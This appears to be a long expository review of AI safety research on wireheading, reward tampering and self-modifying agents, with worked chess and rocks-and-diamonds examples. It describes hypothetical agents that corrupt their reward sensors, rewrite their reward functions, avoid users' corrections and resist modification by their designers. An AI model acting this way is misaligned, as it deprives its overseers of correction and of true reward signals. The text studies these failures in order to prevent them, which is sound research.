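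Even a good model is approximate, so the utility the agent computes from it is too. Hibbard points out in his 2015 book that the agent should update both as it learns, but that an agent maximising its current approximation of utility may try to stop the updates. His first remedy is to have one agent that only learns a model and cannot act, and a second that acts on the model once it is good enough.

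The book also proposes computing utility from human values by having the agent ask the people in its model to rate possible futures. This creates a new opportunity for tampering, because the agent could alter people so that they give higher ratings. Hibbard therefore has the present versions of those people rate the future, so the agent gains nothing by changing their later values.

### The experience machine

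Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the difference between RL agents and utility agents to the philosophical debate about Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974), which offers anyone who enters the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. They observe that an RL agent would enter the machine and a utility agent would not. Hibbard gives a similar explanation of why he does not become a drug addict. His model of the world predicts that addiction would damage his health and his relationships with the people close to him, and he cares about these now.

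A utility agent refuses only if its utility function ignores what the machine displays. Everitt and Hutter divide the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and the condition of the agent's sensors. They prove that if utility depends only on the inner state, the expected utility of every action does too, and the agent has no reason to alter its sensors. If altering the sensors can change the utility of a state by at most a small amount ε, the expected utility of an action is within ε of its value based on the inner state alone.

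They also construct a utility function over states that fails this condition. It takes the correct reward for the true situation, passes it through the corrupted sensor and returns the result. An agent with this function would enter the machine even though its utility is formally a function of the world's state, so defining utility over states is not enough.

### Reward as evidence about an unknown utility function

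Hibbard's approach requires someone to specify the utility function, whereas the designer of an RL agent only has to reward good results. Everitt and Hutter tried to keep this convenience while removing the incentive to tamper. In their method, value reinforcement learning, the agent uses reward to learn about an unknown utility function.

They consider an agent that takes one action a and receives one reward. The action leads to a state s. A person or program called the principal has the true utility function u*, looks at the state and issues an inner reward ř = u*(s). The agent does not see ř. It sees

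r = d_s(ř),

where d_s is a delusion function that describes the condition of the agent's sensor in state s. If the sensor is honest, d_s returns ř unchanged. If the agent has fixed the sensor at 1, d_s returns 1 whatever the principal issued.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. B contains its predictions: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that it will see reward r there. C contains its beliefs about utility: C(u) is the prior probability that u is the true utility function. When the agent sees reward r in state s, it rules out every candidate that does not assign r to s and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The result is C(u | s, r). The value of an action is then

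V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s),

with the sum taken over all states s, rewards r and candidates u.

This formula does not prevent tampering by itself. Every candidate utility function consistent with a reward of r assigns the value r to the state, so their average is also r. V(a) therefore equals the expected reward, and an agent that maximises it behaves exactly like an RL agent.

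Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess agent that can reach a neutral position or a lost one, and can set its sensor however it likes. It considers two utility functions:

| | Prior probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Reaching the neutral position is worth 0 under both functions. If the agent instead loses the game and fixes its sensor at 1, it will see a reward of 1 in a lost position. Only u₂ assigns 1 to that position, so the agent will become certain of u₂, and the plan is worth 1. The agent therefore prefers to lose on purpose and create the evidence that losing is good.

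### The condition that removes the incentive

Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict the agent to actions that pass a test. For every state s that the action might lead to, and every reward r, the two sets of beliefs must agree:

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

C(r | s) is the total prior probability of the candidates that assign r to s. The test therefore compares the rewards the agent expects to see with the rewards it would expect from its beliefs about utility alone.

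In the lost position, the chess agent's beliefs about utility assign probability 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of 1. With the sensor fixed at 1, the agent predicts a reward of 1 with probability 1 instead of 1/3, so the test forbids the plan. Losing with an unaltered sensor passes the test, but its expected utility is only 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The agent therefore prefers the neutral position.

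The general theorem states that for every action that passes the test, the value simplifies to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

where the sum is over states and candidates. The observed reward r no longer appears. The proof takes one step. By Bayes' rule, C(u | s, r) is C(u) · C(r | s, u) divided by C(r | s). The test lets us replace B(r | s) with C(r | s), which cancels the denominator, and summing over r leaves C(u). The agent thus ranks permitted actions by the states they lead to and by its present beliefs about utility, so shifting the evidence gains it nothing.

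The agent can still learn from the reward it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change a person's belief that the fridge contains milk, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

In a 2015 paper, Armstrong studied how value learners can steer what they learn. His example is an agent that can bake one cake or kill three people, and gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It already knows that if it asks which is right, the answer will be cake, and it will then bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. Armstrong's rule, conservation of expected ethics, requires the agent's present probability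 for each utility function to equal the probability it expects to have later. An agent that follows the rule and knows the answer will be cake must already give probability 1 to the utility function that counts cakes.

Armstrong also shows that the simple rule is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three of one option or one of the other, but does not yet know which is the easy one. If it learns nothing about values, it will make three of the easy one and expect a utility of 1.5. If it hears that the right option is the hard one, it will make one and expect a utility of 1, so it avoids hearing this. Cake and death remain equally likely throughout, so the agent never breaks the rule. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact. Everitt and Hutter's version must hold separately in every state that the action could produce.

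Some tampering still passes the test. In the neutral chess position, both candidates predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes. The forum post *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* gives a more alarming case, in which an AI that learns its values from people's answers builds a robot that rewires people to answer at random. This does not bias the expected answer, so it satisfies Armstrong's rule. Everitt and Hutter's theorem removes one motive for such an action, the prospect of more convenient evidence, but the test does not forbid the action.

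### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is useful only under further assumptions. B and C must already agree in every state where the sensor is accurate, or actions that don't tamper with it could fail the test, and at least one action must pass. Everitt and Hutter also assume that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. The proof does not use this last assumption, but without it the agent could not learn the true utility function, because the agent sees only r and never ř.

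They call the last assumption very natural, because people who train RL agents already take it for granted. However, it excludes accidents and interference by others. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a later paper by some of the same researchers, shows how much this matters by studying agents in environments where some states show a false reward. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The robot may suspect that the shower reward is false, but it could equally suspect that the reward for baking cakes is false and the shower reward is real.

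An agent's regret is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. If any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. The problem is much easier if the agent can reach any state and stay there, at least half of the doubtful states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and only a few states are corrupt. Even then, an agent that treats reward purely as evidence does as badly as an RL agent in some sets of environments. With ten doubtful states, of which at most two are corrupt, both can lose 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. Each agent settles on the state that looks best and has no way to learn that its reward there is false.

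Everitt and colleagues conclude that such agents are "not fail-safe". The two papers are compatible because the 2016 theorem is about the agent's motive to corrupt its reward, while the 2017 results are about its ability to recognise corruption. Everitt and Hutter accordingly write in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018) that there are strong limits to what an agent can infer about true utility from a reward signal that may be corrupt.

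### What the designer still has to supply

In value reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the prior C(u) and the predictive model B, which any model-based RL agent already has. The designer does not have to list the actions that count as tampering, or inspect the agent's internal state to find out whether it has altered its sensors. This is an advantage over Hibbard's method when the agent's model is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

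Finding a prior that agrees with B is difficult, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do it. They suggest starting with a few states where the designer is sure the sensor is accurate. The rewards that B predicts in those states give a set of equations for C(u). They tried this in a small simulation with five inner states, four sensor settings, seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions. Two well-chosen states with an accurate sensor were enough to recover the prior. The RL agent always chose the setting that fixed its sensor at the maximum reward of 3. The agent with the test chose only permitted actions, and in most configurations of the simulation, all of these left the sensor accurate.

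The designer must also exclude candidate utility functions that return whatever the corrupted sensor shows, or give them very little prior probability. These functions are consistent with every reward the agent could ever see, so no evidence will rule them out. If they have enough prior probability, the agent may tamper to satisfy them.

The theorem also covers only a single action. An agent that acts repeatedly and maximises the simplified formula directly, without the test, would never learn anything about utility if C(u) stayed fixed. If the designer updated C(u) after each reward, the agent would maximise a different function at each step. Everitt and Hutter expect such an agent to avoid learning so that its later selves keep similar goals, and in the extreme case to remove its own ability to learn.

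## 2016: Which utility function judges a changed agent

Value reinforcement learning removes a motive for falsifying evidence, but an agent that can edit its own code could still change its goals. In a companion paper, Everitt and colleagues asked when an agent would do this and whether the change would harm its original objective. Omohundro had argued informally that agents protect their goals. Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this claim and identified two kinds of agent for which it fails.

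### Actions that choose the next policy

In the ordinary model, the agent sends an action to the environment and gets a percept back. Everitt and colleagues give each action two parts:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁).

The first part, ǎₜ, is what the agent does in the world, such as a chess move. The second part, πₜ₊₁, is the policy that will choose its next action. To stay unchanged, an agent selects its present policy again. In another version of the model, the agent instead selects its next utility function, uₜ₊₁, and then follows the best policy for that function.

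Choosing a utility function gives the agent the same range of future behaviour as choosing a policy. Any policy is the best one for the utility function that gives 1 when the latest action is the one the policy would take, and 0 otherwise.

The model covers accidents as well as deliberate rewrites. A humanoid robot might plug itself into a terminal and patch its code, or a Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its computer, and either will then choose its actions differently. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a policy chooses actions based on the whole history so far. An agent that behaves differently after new experience may still be following the same policy.

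Everitt and colleagues let the agent make any modification at any step. This exaggerates what a real machine could do, but it makes a positive result stronger. If an agent with unlimited access to itself makes only harmless changes, an agent with less access has fewer ways to go wrong. The one technical restriction is that the agent picks its next policy from a list of names, such as all computer programs, and some policies have no name. No list can name every policy, because each policy is itself a rule for picking from the list, and there are always more such rules than entries.

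The proofs also assume modification independence, which means that percepts and utilities depend on what the agent does in the world and not on how it has modified itself. The utility function therefore contains no penalty for self-modification. A designer could add one, but some modifications are useful, such as new code that runs faster and behaves the same way. It may be hard to write a function that permits only the useful changes.

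The paper measures an agent's performance by the expected discounted total of its original utility function, u₁, given what the agent will actually do after its modifications. This assumes that u₁ expresses what the designer wants.

### Three ways to value a plan

The three agents in the paper add up utility over future steps in different ways. Let t be the present step, hₖ the history up to the end of step k, and γ the discount factor. Each sum runs from k = t to infinity.

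- The hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ). It scores each step with the utility function it will have just after that step.
- The ignorant agent maximises the expected value of Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ). It scores every step with its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if its present policy would go on choosing them.
- The realistic agent maximises the same sum as the ignorant agent, but predicts each later action from the policy that will be in force at that step.

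Everitt and colleagues compare them as follows.

| Agent | Utility function that judges | Policy assumed to choose later actions | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Promotes it | Turns into an agent that only tries to survive |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | Indifferent to it | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Current | Future | Discourages it | Resists modification, including correction by its designers |

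"Ignorant" describes the calculation, not necessarily the agent's knowledge. An agent could accurately model what a rewrite would do and still leave the effect out when it values its plans. More often, the calculation is ignorant because the design assumes that actions can only affect the outside world. The realistic agent is change-considering, because its plans account for the fact that a changed objective would change its later actions. Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna later adopted the equivalent term "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency.

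### The chess agent's choice

The paper's running example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its initial utility function returns the latest reward. The agent then discovers a bug in the interface that lets it submit a command replacing this function with "return 1".

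Suppose γ = 0.9 and good play brings an average reward of 0.6 per step. The discount weights add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so good play is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. After the rewrite, the agent will regard every move as perfect and have no reason to look for good ones. Suppose its careless play then brings 0.1 per step. In the model, the agent makes the rewrite together with a move, so it can still earn 0.6 on the present step. The three agents value the two options like this:

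| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it with "return 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent scores the future with the new function and gets 1 at every step. The ignorant agent scores it with the old function but assumes that it will keep playing well, so the rewrite seems to change nothing. The realistic agent foresees the careless play and scores it with the old function. Its total is 1.5, made up of 0.6 for the present step and 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 for the rest. The designer would get the same total from any of the three agents after a rewrite.

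### Where self-modification does harm

Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic agent's choice. After any history, no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that always installs the function "return 1", whatever world actions it takes. The proof is that utility is at most 1 per step, so the total cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and this policy always reaches that bound. With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10. The agent gets it even if its first move is illegal, because the new function already scores that move.

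Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem holds even if the hedonistic agent correctly predicts how the rewrite will change its later moves. The agent foresees that it will play badly, but its new utility function doesn't count bad play as a loss.

The paper leaves open what the agent does afterwards. In the worst case, it behaves like Ring and Orseau's survival agent and prevents anyone from restoring the old function. It may instead be indifferent to being shut down. In the paper's model, only the agent can change the utility function, so the survival scenario is a warning and not part of the theorem.

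Theorem 15 states that two policies have equal ignorant values if they differ only in which successor they install after one particular history, provided the utility function and all the available policies are modification-independent. Both policies take the same world action after that history, so the probabilities of the next percept are the same. The ignorant agent also assumes that its present policy will choose every later action, whichever successor it has installed. The predicted histories therefore match, and so do their utilities.

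This makes an ignorant agent indifferent to every self-modification, so it will neither seek out nor avoid a harmful rewrite. Suppose two routes look equally good to the Mars rover, but on one of them a collision would damage its computer. The rover counts any utility it would lose directly in the collision against that route, but not the damage to its computer.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless "if and only if" the agent foresees its consequences and judges them with its current utility function. The "only if" means that harmlessness isn't guaranteed unless both conditions hold. An ignorant agent that happened to break ties the right way would never harm itself, but its objective doesn't ensure this. Shorter summaries can omit the condition about foresight. *The Veto Variable* (2026), for example, describes self-modification as harmless exactly when the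 agent uses its current utility function, but then adds that the ignorant agent, which also uses its current function, is at risk through indifference.

### Why the realistic agent's changes are harmless

Performance is the expected total of u₁ given the agent's real future actions. A realistic agent maximises exactly this at the start, so Everitt and colleagues call its good performance "nearly tautological". But the first policy chooses only the first action, so they need a proof that the policies the agent later installs are as good as the first.

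Let Q₁(h, a) be the realistic value of taking action a after history h, as judged by u₁. Theorem 16 assumes modification independence and an initial policy π₁ that maximises realistic value. It states that at every step t, whatever percepts have arrived,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)),

where h contains the actions the agent has actually taken. However often the agent has rewritten itself, its present policy chooses an action that is as good by the original utility function as the one the original policy would choose.

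The proof is by induction on time steps. At the first step, π₁ chooses the best action by assumption. Now suppose the policy at step t also chooses the best action, but this action installs a successor that would do worse than π₁ after some percept. The agent could have made the same move and installed π₁ instead. Modifications do not affect percepts, so each percept would have been just as likely. With π₁, the agent would do better after that percept and at least as well after every other. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so installing π₁ has a higher expected value, which contradicts the assumption that the action at step t was the best one. The successor must therefore choose the best action too, and the argument repeats for the next step.

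Suppose a successor would lose 2 units of future utility after a reply that the chess agent expects from its opponent with probability 0.01. Installing the successor lowers expected utility by 0.9 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.018, which is enough for a perfect maximiser to reject it.

Hibbard had proved a similar result in 2012 for agents that change their policy only for a strict improvement. He showed that such agents never modify themselves. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine follows the same rule, and Hibbard thought it reasonable because an agent has no reason to modify itself without a gain. Everitt and colleagues object that his proof shows only that one optimal policy is safe. Under the same rule, even an ignorant agent would never modify itself, because it expects no gain or loss from any modification, so the result doesn't distinguish an agent that sees the danger from one that doesn't.

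Theorem 16 holds without the rule, however the agent breaks ties. It covers all optimal policies, which the paper calls "essentially" non-modifying because the agent may still rewrite itself in ways that leave its performance unchanged. This is more useful for safety, because a designer usually cannot choose which of several equally good policies a machine will settle on. Hibbard also assumed that an optimal policy exists. This is not obvious when there are infinitely many possible modifications, and Everitt and colleagues prove it in an appendix. They match each self-modifying policy with an ordinary policy that takes the same actions in the world, and show that the two have the same value.

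### Agents that are slightly less than perfect

Theorem 16 requires a perfect maximiser. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) instead examines an agent whose initial choice has a value within a small amount ε of the best possible.

If the agent's later policy loses an expected δ of future utility, measured from step t, discounting reduces that loss to γᵗ⁻¹δ as measured from step 1. The agent tolerates a loss of up to ε at step 1, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). For a perfect maximiser, ε is 0 and so is δ, which gives a much shorter proof of Theorem 16. Tětek and colleagues prove the equality only with probability 1, and criticise the original paper for claiming it in every case. The two versions differ only if the agent considers some percepts impossible, which the definitions in both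 papers exclude.

For any ε above 0, however, the possible loss grows exponentially. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it is about 1 by step 45 and reaches the maximum of 10 at step 67. An agent that could earn 1 at every step might install a series of policies that act perfectly for 66 steps and then earn nothing forever. Discounted to step 1, the loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or slightly less than 0.01, so the agent may accept it, even though people who depend on the agent get nothing from step 67 onward.

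This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this way. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent. But their result shows that Theorem 16 does not hold even approximately for approximately rational agents, which include any agent that someone could build.

Errors of knowledge are less dangerous. A perfect maximiser whose utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers. The bound is the same with or without self-modification and doesn't grow over time, because the agent keeps protecting a function that is almost right. Tětek and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent with slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, but in their model the agent still knows exactly which policy each modification will install.

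### Does rationality require the current utility function?

The theorems describe how an agent behaves once its way of valuing the future is fixed. They do not show that every rational agent must be realistic, a claim philosophers have recently disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means required for any goal it has.

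In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unpainted. She works towards the goal on the first day, while she has it, and does nothing for it on the second, when she no longer does. The paper concludes that she is never irrational in her choice of means.

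The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that her decision will prevent it. A realistic agent reasons as the critic does, so it would value pressing the button at 1 and not pressing it at 0.

In the forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a reader suggested that the argument just restates Theorem 14. Rhyss disagreed, because the paper does not predict that agents will change their goals, and abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything. The arguments do differ, because a hedonistic agent gains from adopting an easy goal, while on Rhyss's account Marian has no failure to count against either option, so they tie. Her position is closer to the ignorant agent's, although she foresees what will happen.

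Another commenter pointed out that an agent might score the whole future by its initial values or score each moment by the values it has at that moment, and that only the first kind of agent would preserve its goals. Rhyss found it plausible that people will build agents of the first kind, but regarded this as an assumption that does not follow from rationality alone. Whether an agent preserves its goals depends on how it values the future, so a designer cannot rely on intelligence to make it do so.

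### What Theorem 16 leaves open

The theorem applies only to histories that the agent's own choices can produce. If the chess agent always opens with a knight, it may install a successor that would play nonsense after a pawn opening. This flaw has no effect while the agent chooses all its own moves. But if an operator or a fault replaces one of them, the agent may face a position that the theorem doesn't cover.

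The agent must also know what its modifications do. In the model, it selects its next policy explicitly, whereas a real rover would have to learn that a certain rock can damage its computer. Everitt and colleagues say an important next step is to replace this assumption with a general ability to learn about such consequences. A realistic agent that is wrong about what a command does could still install "return 1" by mistake.

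Many learning algorithms do not meet the conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that model-free agents cannot judge future scenarios by their current utility function, because they learn the value of actions without predicting what will follow. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning estimate the value of the best future actions, not the actions the agent will actually take, so they fail to predict how a modification will affect later behaviour. The review adds that a learned reward function may itself endorse self-modification.

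Modification independence can fail too. Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna's paper on reward tampering gives the example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. The change affects how others treat the agent, so it may be worth making even by the agent's current standards.

The theorem also does not rule out tampering with the percepts that the utility function takes as input. Everitt and colleagues reserve the word "wireheading" for this and treat it as separate from self-modification. Suppose the chess agent can use one step, for a reward of 0, to alter the chess program so that it sends a reward of 1 from then on. The agent's current utility function still returns the latest reward, so the plan is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 6 for good play. A realistic agent would therefore leave its utility function unchanged and alter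 the chess program.

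## 2019–2021: Judging the future by the current reward function

In a 2019 paper, which they rewrote in 2021, Everitt and Hutter, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, modelled the reward function (the program that computes the reward) as a part of the environment that the agent may be able to change. They drew the environment as a graph to find out whether the agent could gain by changing the reward function.

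An agent that gains nothing from tampering has no more reason to tamper when it becomes more capable. In a blog post on the same work, Everitt and colleagues add that, with a clear design principle and a precise account of the problem it solves, "we don't have to guess which agents are safe".

### Reading a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that the first node may causally affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node to a square means that the agent knows the node's value when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop. For each decision, the agent chooses a policy that uses only the information from the dotted arrows, and it tries to maximise the expected sum of the diamonds.

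The arrows show only which variables may depend on which. Separate probability distributions specify how strong each dependence is and whether it raises or lowers the reward, for example by giving the chance of each next state after each action.

An event is an instrumental goal for the agent if the agent can cause it and it would increase the observed reward. In the diagram, such an event must lie on a directed path, which follows the arrows from a decision to a reward. For the delivery robot, one path leads from its action through the parcels to the reward, and another leads from its action through the counter's program to the reward. The weather affects how many parcels arrive, but no arrow leads from the robot's action to the weather, so controlling the weather cannot be an instrumental goal. The robot may also write a log, but no path leads from the log to the reward, so changing the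 log's contents cannot be an instrumental goal either.

A missing path therefore rules out an instrumental goal, whatever the probabilities are. A path that is present does not prove that the goal exists, because an arrow only means that an influence is possible. If the depot's computer rejects every command the robot sends, a cautious designer may still draw an arrow from the robot's action to the counter, even though the counter's program will be the same whatever the robot does. Everitt and Hutter therefore use the diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal is absent. Even this conclusion depends on a correct diagram. If the designer forgets that the robot and the depot share a network, the diagram will lack a path that the robot can use.

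Some paths reach the reward only through the agent's later decisions. Suppose the robot gets a traffic report before it chooses a route. The report affects the reward only by affecting the robot's choice, so a report that understates the traffic would not help the robot. The robot's only possible reason to influence the report is to make it more informative about the traffic.

### A decision process whose reward function can change

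The model builds on the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Everitt and Hutter add the implemented reward function at each step, Θₜ, and the intended reward function, Θ∗. At step t, the observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ) and the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ∗). The implemented function can change between steps, with probabilities

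P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, Θ∗, Sₜ, Aₜ),

where Aₜ is the agent's action. This expression covers both corrections by the user and interference by the agent. The user's corrections depend on Θ∗, because the user wants the function to match the intended one. The agent's interference works through the state and the action.

The designer assumes that the implemented reward function will eventually match the intended one under certain conditions, for instance if the agent leaves the source code and the training feedback alone. Formally, these conditions are a set of permitted combinations of state and action, and the agent tampers if it influences the reward function by breaking one of them. Dodging a correction can therefore be tampering, just as rewriting the program can. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to design its own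 update, which installs a reward function that always returns the maximum.

The agent's first action can affect the next reward in two ways:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

On the upper path, the agent changes the state of the world and the reward function scores the result, while on the lower path it changes the reward function itself and can leave the world as it was. Users usually care about the state, not the function, so they want the agent to get its reward by the upper path. A change to the function can also last, because Θ₂ affects Θ₃ and so on. One edit may therefore raise the reward at every later step.

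The paper compares this to experiments from 1954, in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats became addicted to pressing the button that stimulated them, and forgot to eat and sleep.

### Rocks and diamonds

The running example in the 2021 version is a small grid with one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent moves an object by walking into it from the next square. The designer wants the diamond in the goal area and the rocks outside it. At each step, the observed reward is

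Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each of the two parameters is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile in the grid. The agent flips a parameter's sign by standing on its tile. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the parameters take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. They start the wrong way round, so the implemented function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The designer's conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

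The rewards per step are as follows.

| Objects in the goal area | Initial function (diamond −1, rock +1) | After tampering (diamond +1, rock +1) | Intended function (diamond +1, rock −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond only | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both rocks only | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Diamond and both rocks | 1 | 3 | −1 |

For example, when all three objects are in the goal area, the initial function gives 1 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 1. The highest possible reward per step is 2 under the initial function, 3 after tampering and 1 under the intended function.

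An RL agent that plans perfectly will therefore avoid the user, step on the diamond tile once and bring in everything. It then observes a reward of 3 per step, while its intended reward is −1. If it visited the user instead and left the parameters alone afterwards, it could observe at most 1 per step.

Whether the agent gets more reward by flipping the diamond parameter also depends on how much time it has. Suppose it needs 10 steps to gather the two rocks, and 15 to flip the parameter and gather all three objects, and count only the rewards after this work is done. In an episode of 40 steps, gathering rocks under the initial function yields 30 × 2 = 60 and tampering yields 25 × 3 = 75, so the agent flips the parameter. In an episode of 20 steps, the totals are 10 × 2 = 20 and 5 × 3 = 15, so it doesn't. It still avoids the user, because a correction would make the rocks count against it.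 The same paths exist in both episodes, so we cannot predict the agent's choice from the diagram alone.

### Changing the sum

At step k, the RL agent maximises the expected sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over the remaining steps t. Current-reward-function optimisation replaces Θₜ with Θₖ, so the agent scores every state with the reward function in force when it plans. Everitt and Hutter credit the idea to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine and suggest that he may have been the first to encounter the problem.

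In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the agent at step 1 scores every plan with the initial reward function. In the 40-step episode, gathering rocks still scores 60. Flipping the diamond parameter and bringing in everything now scores only 25 × 1 = 25, because the initial function counts the diamond as a loss.

The diagram changes in the same way. The rewards that matter to the agent at step 1 now have arrows only from Θ₁, not from Θ₂ or Θ₃. The agent cannot influence Θ₁, because it comes before the agent's first action. The path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ has disappeared, whatever the probabilities, episode length or level of skill.

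A longer causal path may remain, because the reward function in force at step 2 determines what the agent will try to achieve then, which affects the state at step 3. A change-considering agent takes this into account and may have an incentive to protect its reward function, while a change-ignoring agent plans as if Θ₁ would govern all its later actions.

Under the new sum, the agent's objective also changes whenever the reward function does. If the function changes from rewarding rocks to rewarding diamonds, the agent may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. The paper calls such behaviour time-inconsistent. Each action makes sense under the function in force at the time, but the sequence wastes effort under both functions.

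The new sum also doesn't make the initial function correct. An agent that keeps this function and gathers the two rocks has an intended reward of −2 per step, which is worse than the −1 of the agent that tampers. It follows the wrong function more closely by leaving out the diamond. This outcome is specific to the example, but it shows that the designer may still need to correct an agent that has no direct incentive to tamper.

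### Query access to the reward function

An ordinary RL agent receives a reward only for the state it is in. To calculate the new sum, the agent must be able to score states it has only predicted. Everitt and Hutter call this query access, meaning that the agent can give the reward function a description of any state and get back a number.

In the simpler, change-ignoring version, the agent plans as follows:

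1. It takes a possible policy and uses its model of the world to predict the states that would follow until the end of the episode.
2. It runs the current reward function on each predicted state and adds up the results.
3. It repeats this for every other policy and takes the first action of the one with the highest expected total.
4. At the next step, it plans again with the reward function then in force.

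The model of the world only has to predict states. No step asks how much reward the agent will receive.

An agent that plans with a model can still have an incentive to tamper with its reward. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter note that many model-based agents also learn to predict reward from the rewards they have observed. Suppose such an agent has all three objects in the goal area, for a reward of 1 per step, and then accidentally walks over the diamond tile, which raises its reward to 3. After this happens a few times, a good model will predict higher rewards for plans that cross the tile, and the agent will come to prefer them. If the agent instead used the initial function to evaluate the same three objects, the reward would still be 1. Predicted rewards can look the same as the initial function's output until the training data include rewards from tampering. After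 that, more accurate predictions make tampering more attractive.

Query access to the reward function is often easy to provide, because the function is usually a program on a nearby computer. If a person gives each reward instead, the designer must first train a program on that person's judgements. Query access is harder still to provide for sensors. The relationship between the world and a camera image is complex and mostly outside the designer's control, so the designer cannot simply give the agent a correct model of it to query.

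The method also relies on the agent's predictions. A planner that searches through many policies may find one that scores well only because its model of the world is wrong. The model might predict a diamond in the goal area when the agent has actually pushed it against a wall. Other researchers had already seen model-based agents exploit such errors. Everitt and Hutter think this problem is probably less dangerous than tampering because it usually makes the agent ineffective, whereas an agent that tampers with its reward often remains capable while it pursues the wrong goal.

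### Three assumptions about the reward function

The new sum removes the direct path from the reward function to the reward, but the agent could still benefit in other ways from changing the function. Everitt and Hutter rule these out with three assumptions, each corresponding to arrows missing from the diagram.

- **The reward function is private.** It has no direct effect on the state of the world, so there are no arrows from Θₜ to any state.
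- **The reward function is state-based.** The score for a step depends only on the state at that step, and not on which reward function is in force then.
- **The reward function is uninformative.** Once the agent knows the present state and action, the reward functions so far tell it nothing more about the next state: P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ, Θ₁, …, Θₜ) = P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ).

Privacy fails if other people or machines can read the reward function and respond to it, as with the agent that rewrites its function to appear cooperative. Suppose the grid also had ten more rocks behind a gate that opened only while the diamond parameter was +1. The agent's initial function gives 2 per step for the two rocks outside the gate. If the agent flipped the parameter, it could bring in all twelve rocks and the diamond, which the initial function values at 12 − 1 = 11 per step. The agent would therefore tamper with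 its function even though it judged the future by the current one.

Omohundro describes an agent that values the total time for which its stored utility function is zero. This breaks the assumption that the utility function is state-based. The agent's current function depends on what the stored function will be later, so the agent has a reason to change the stored function.

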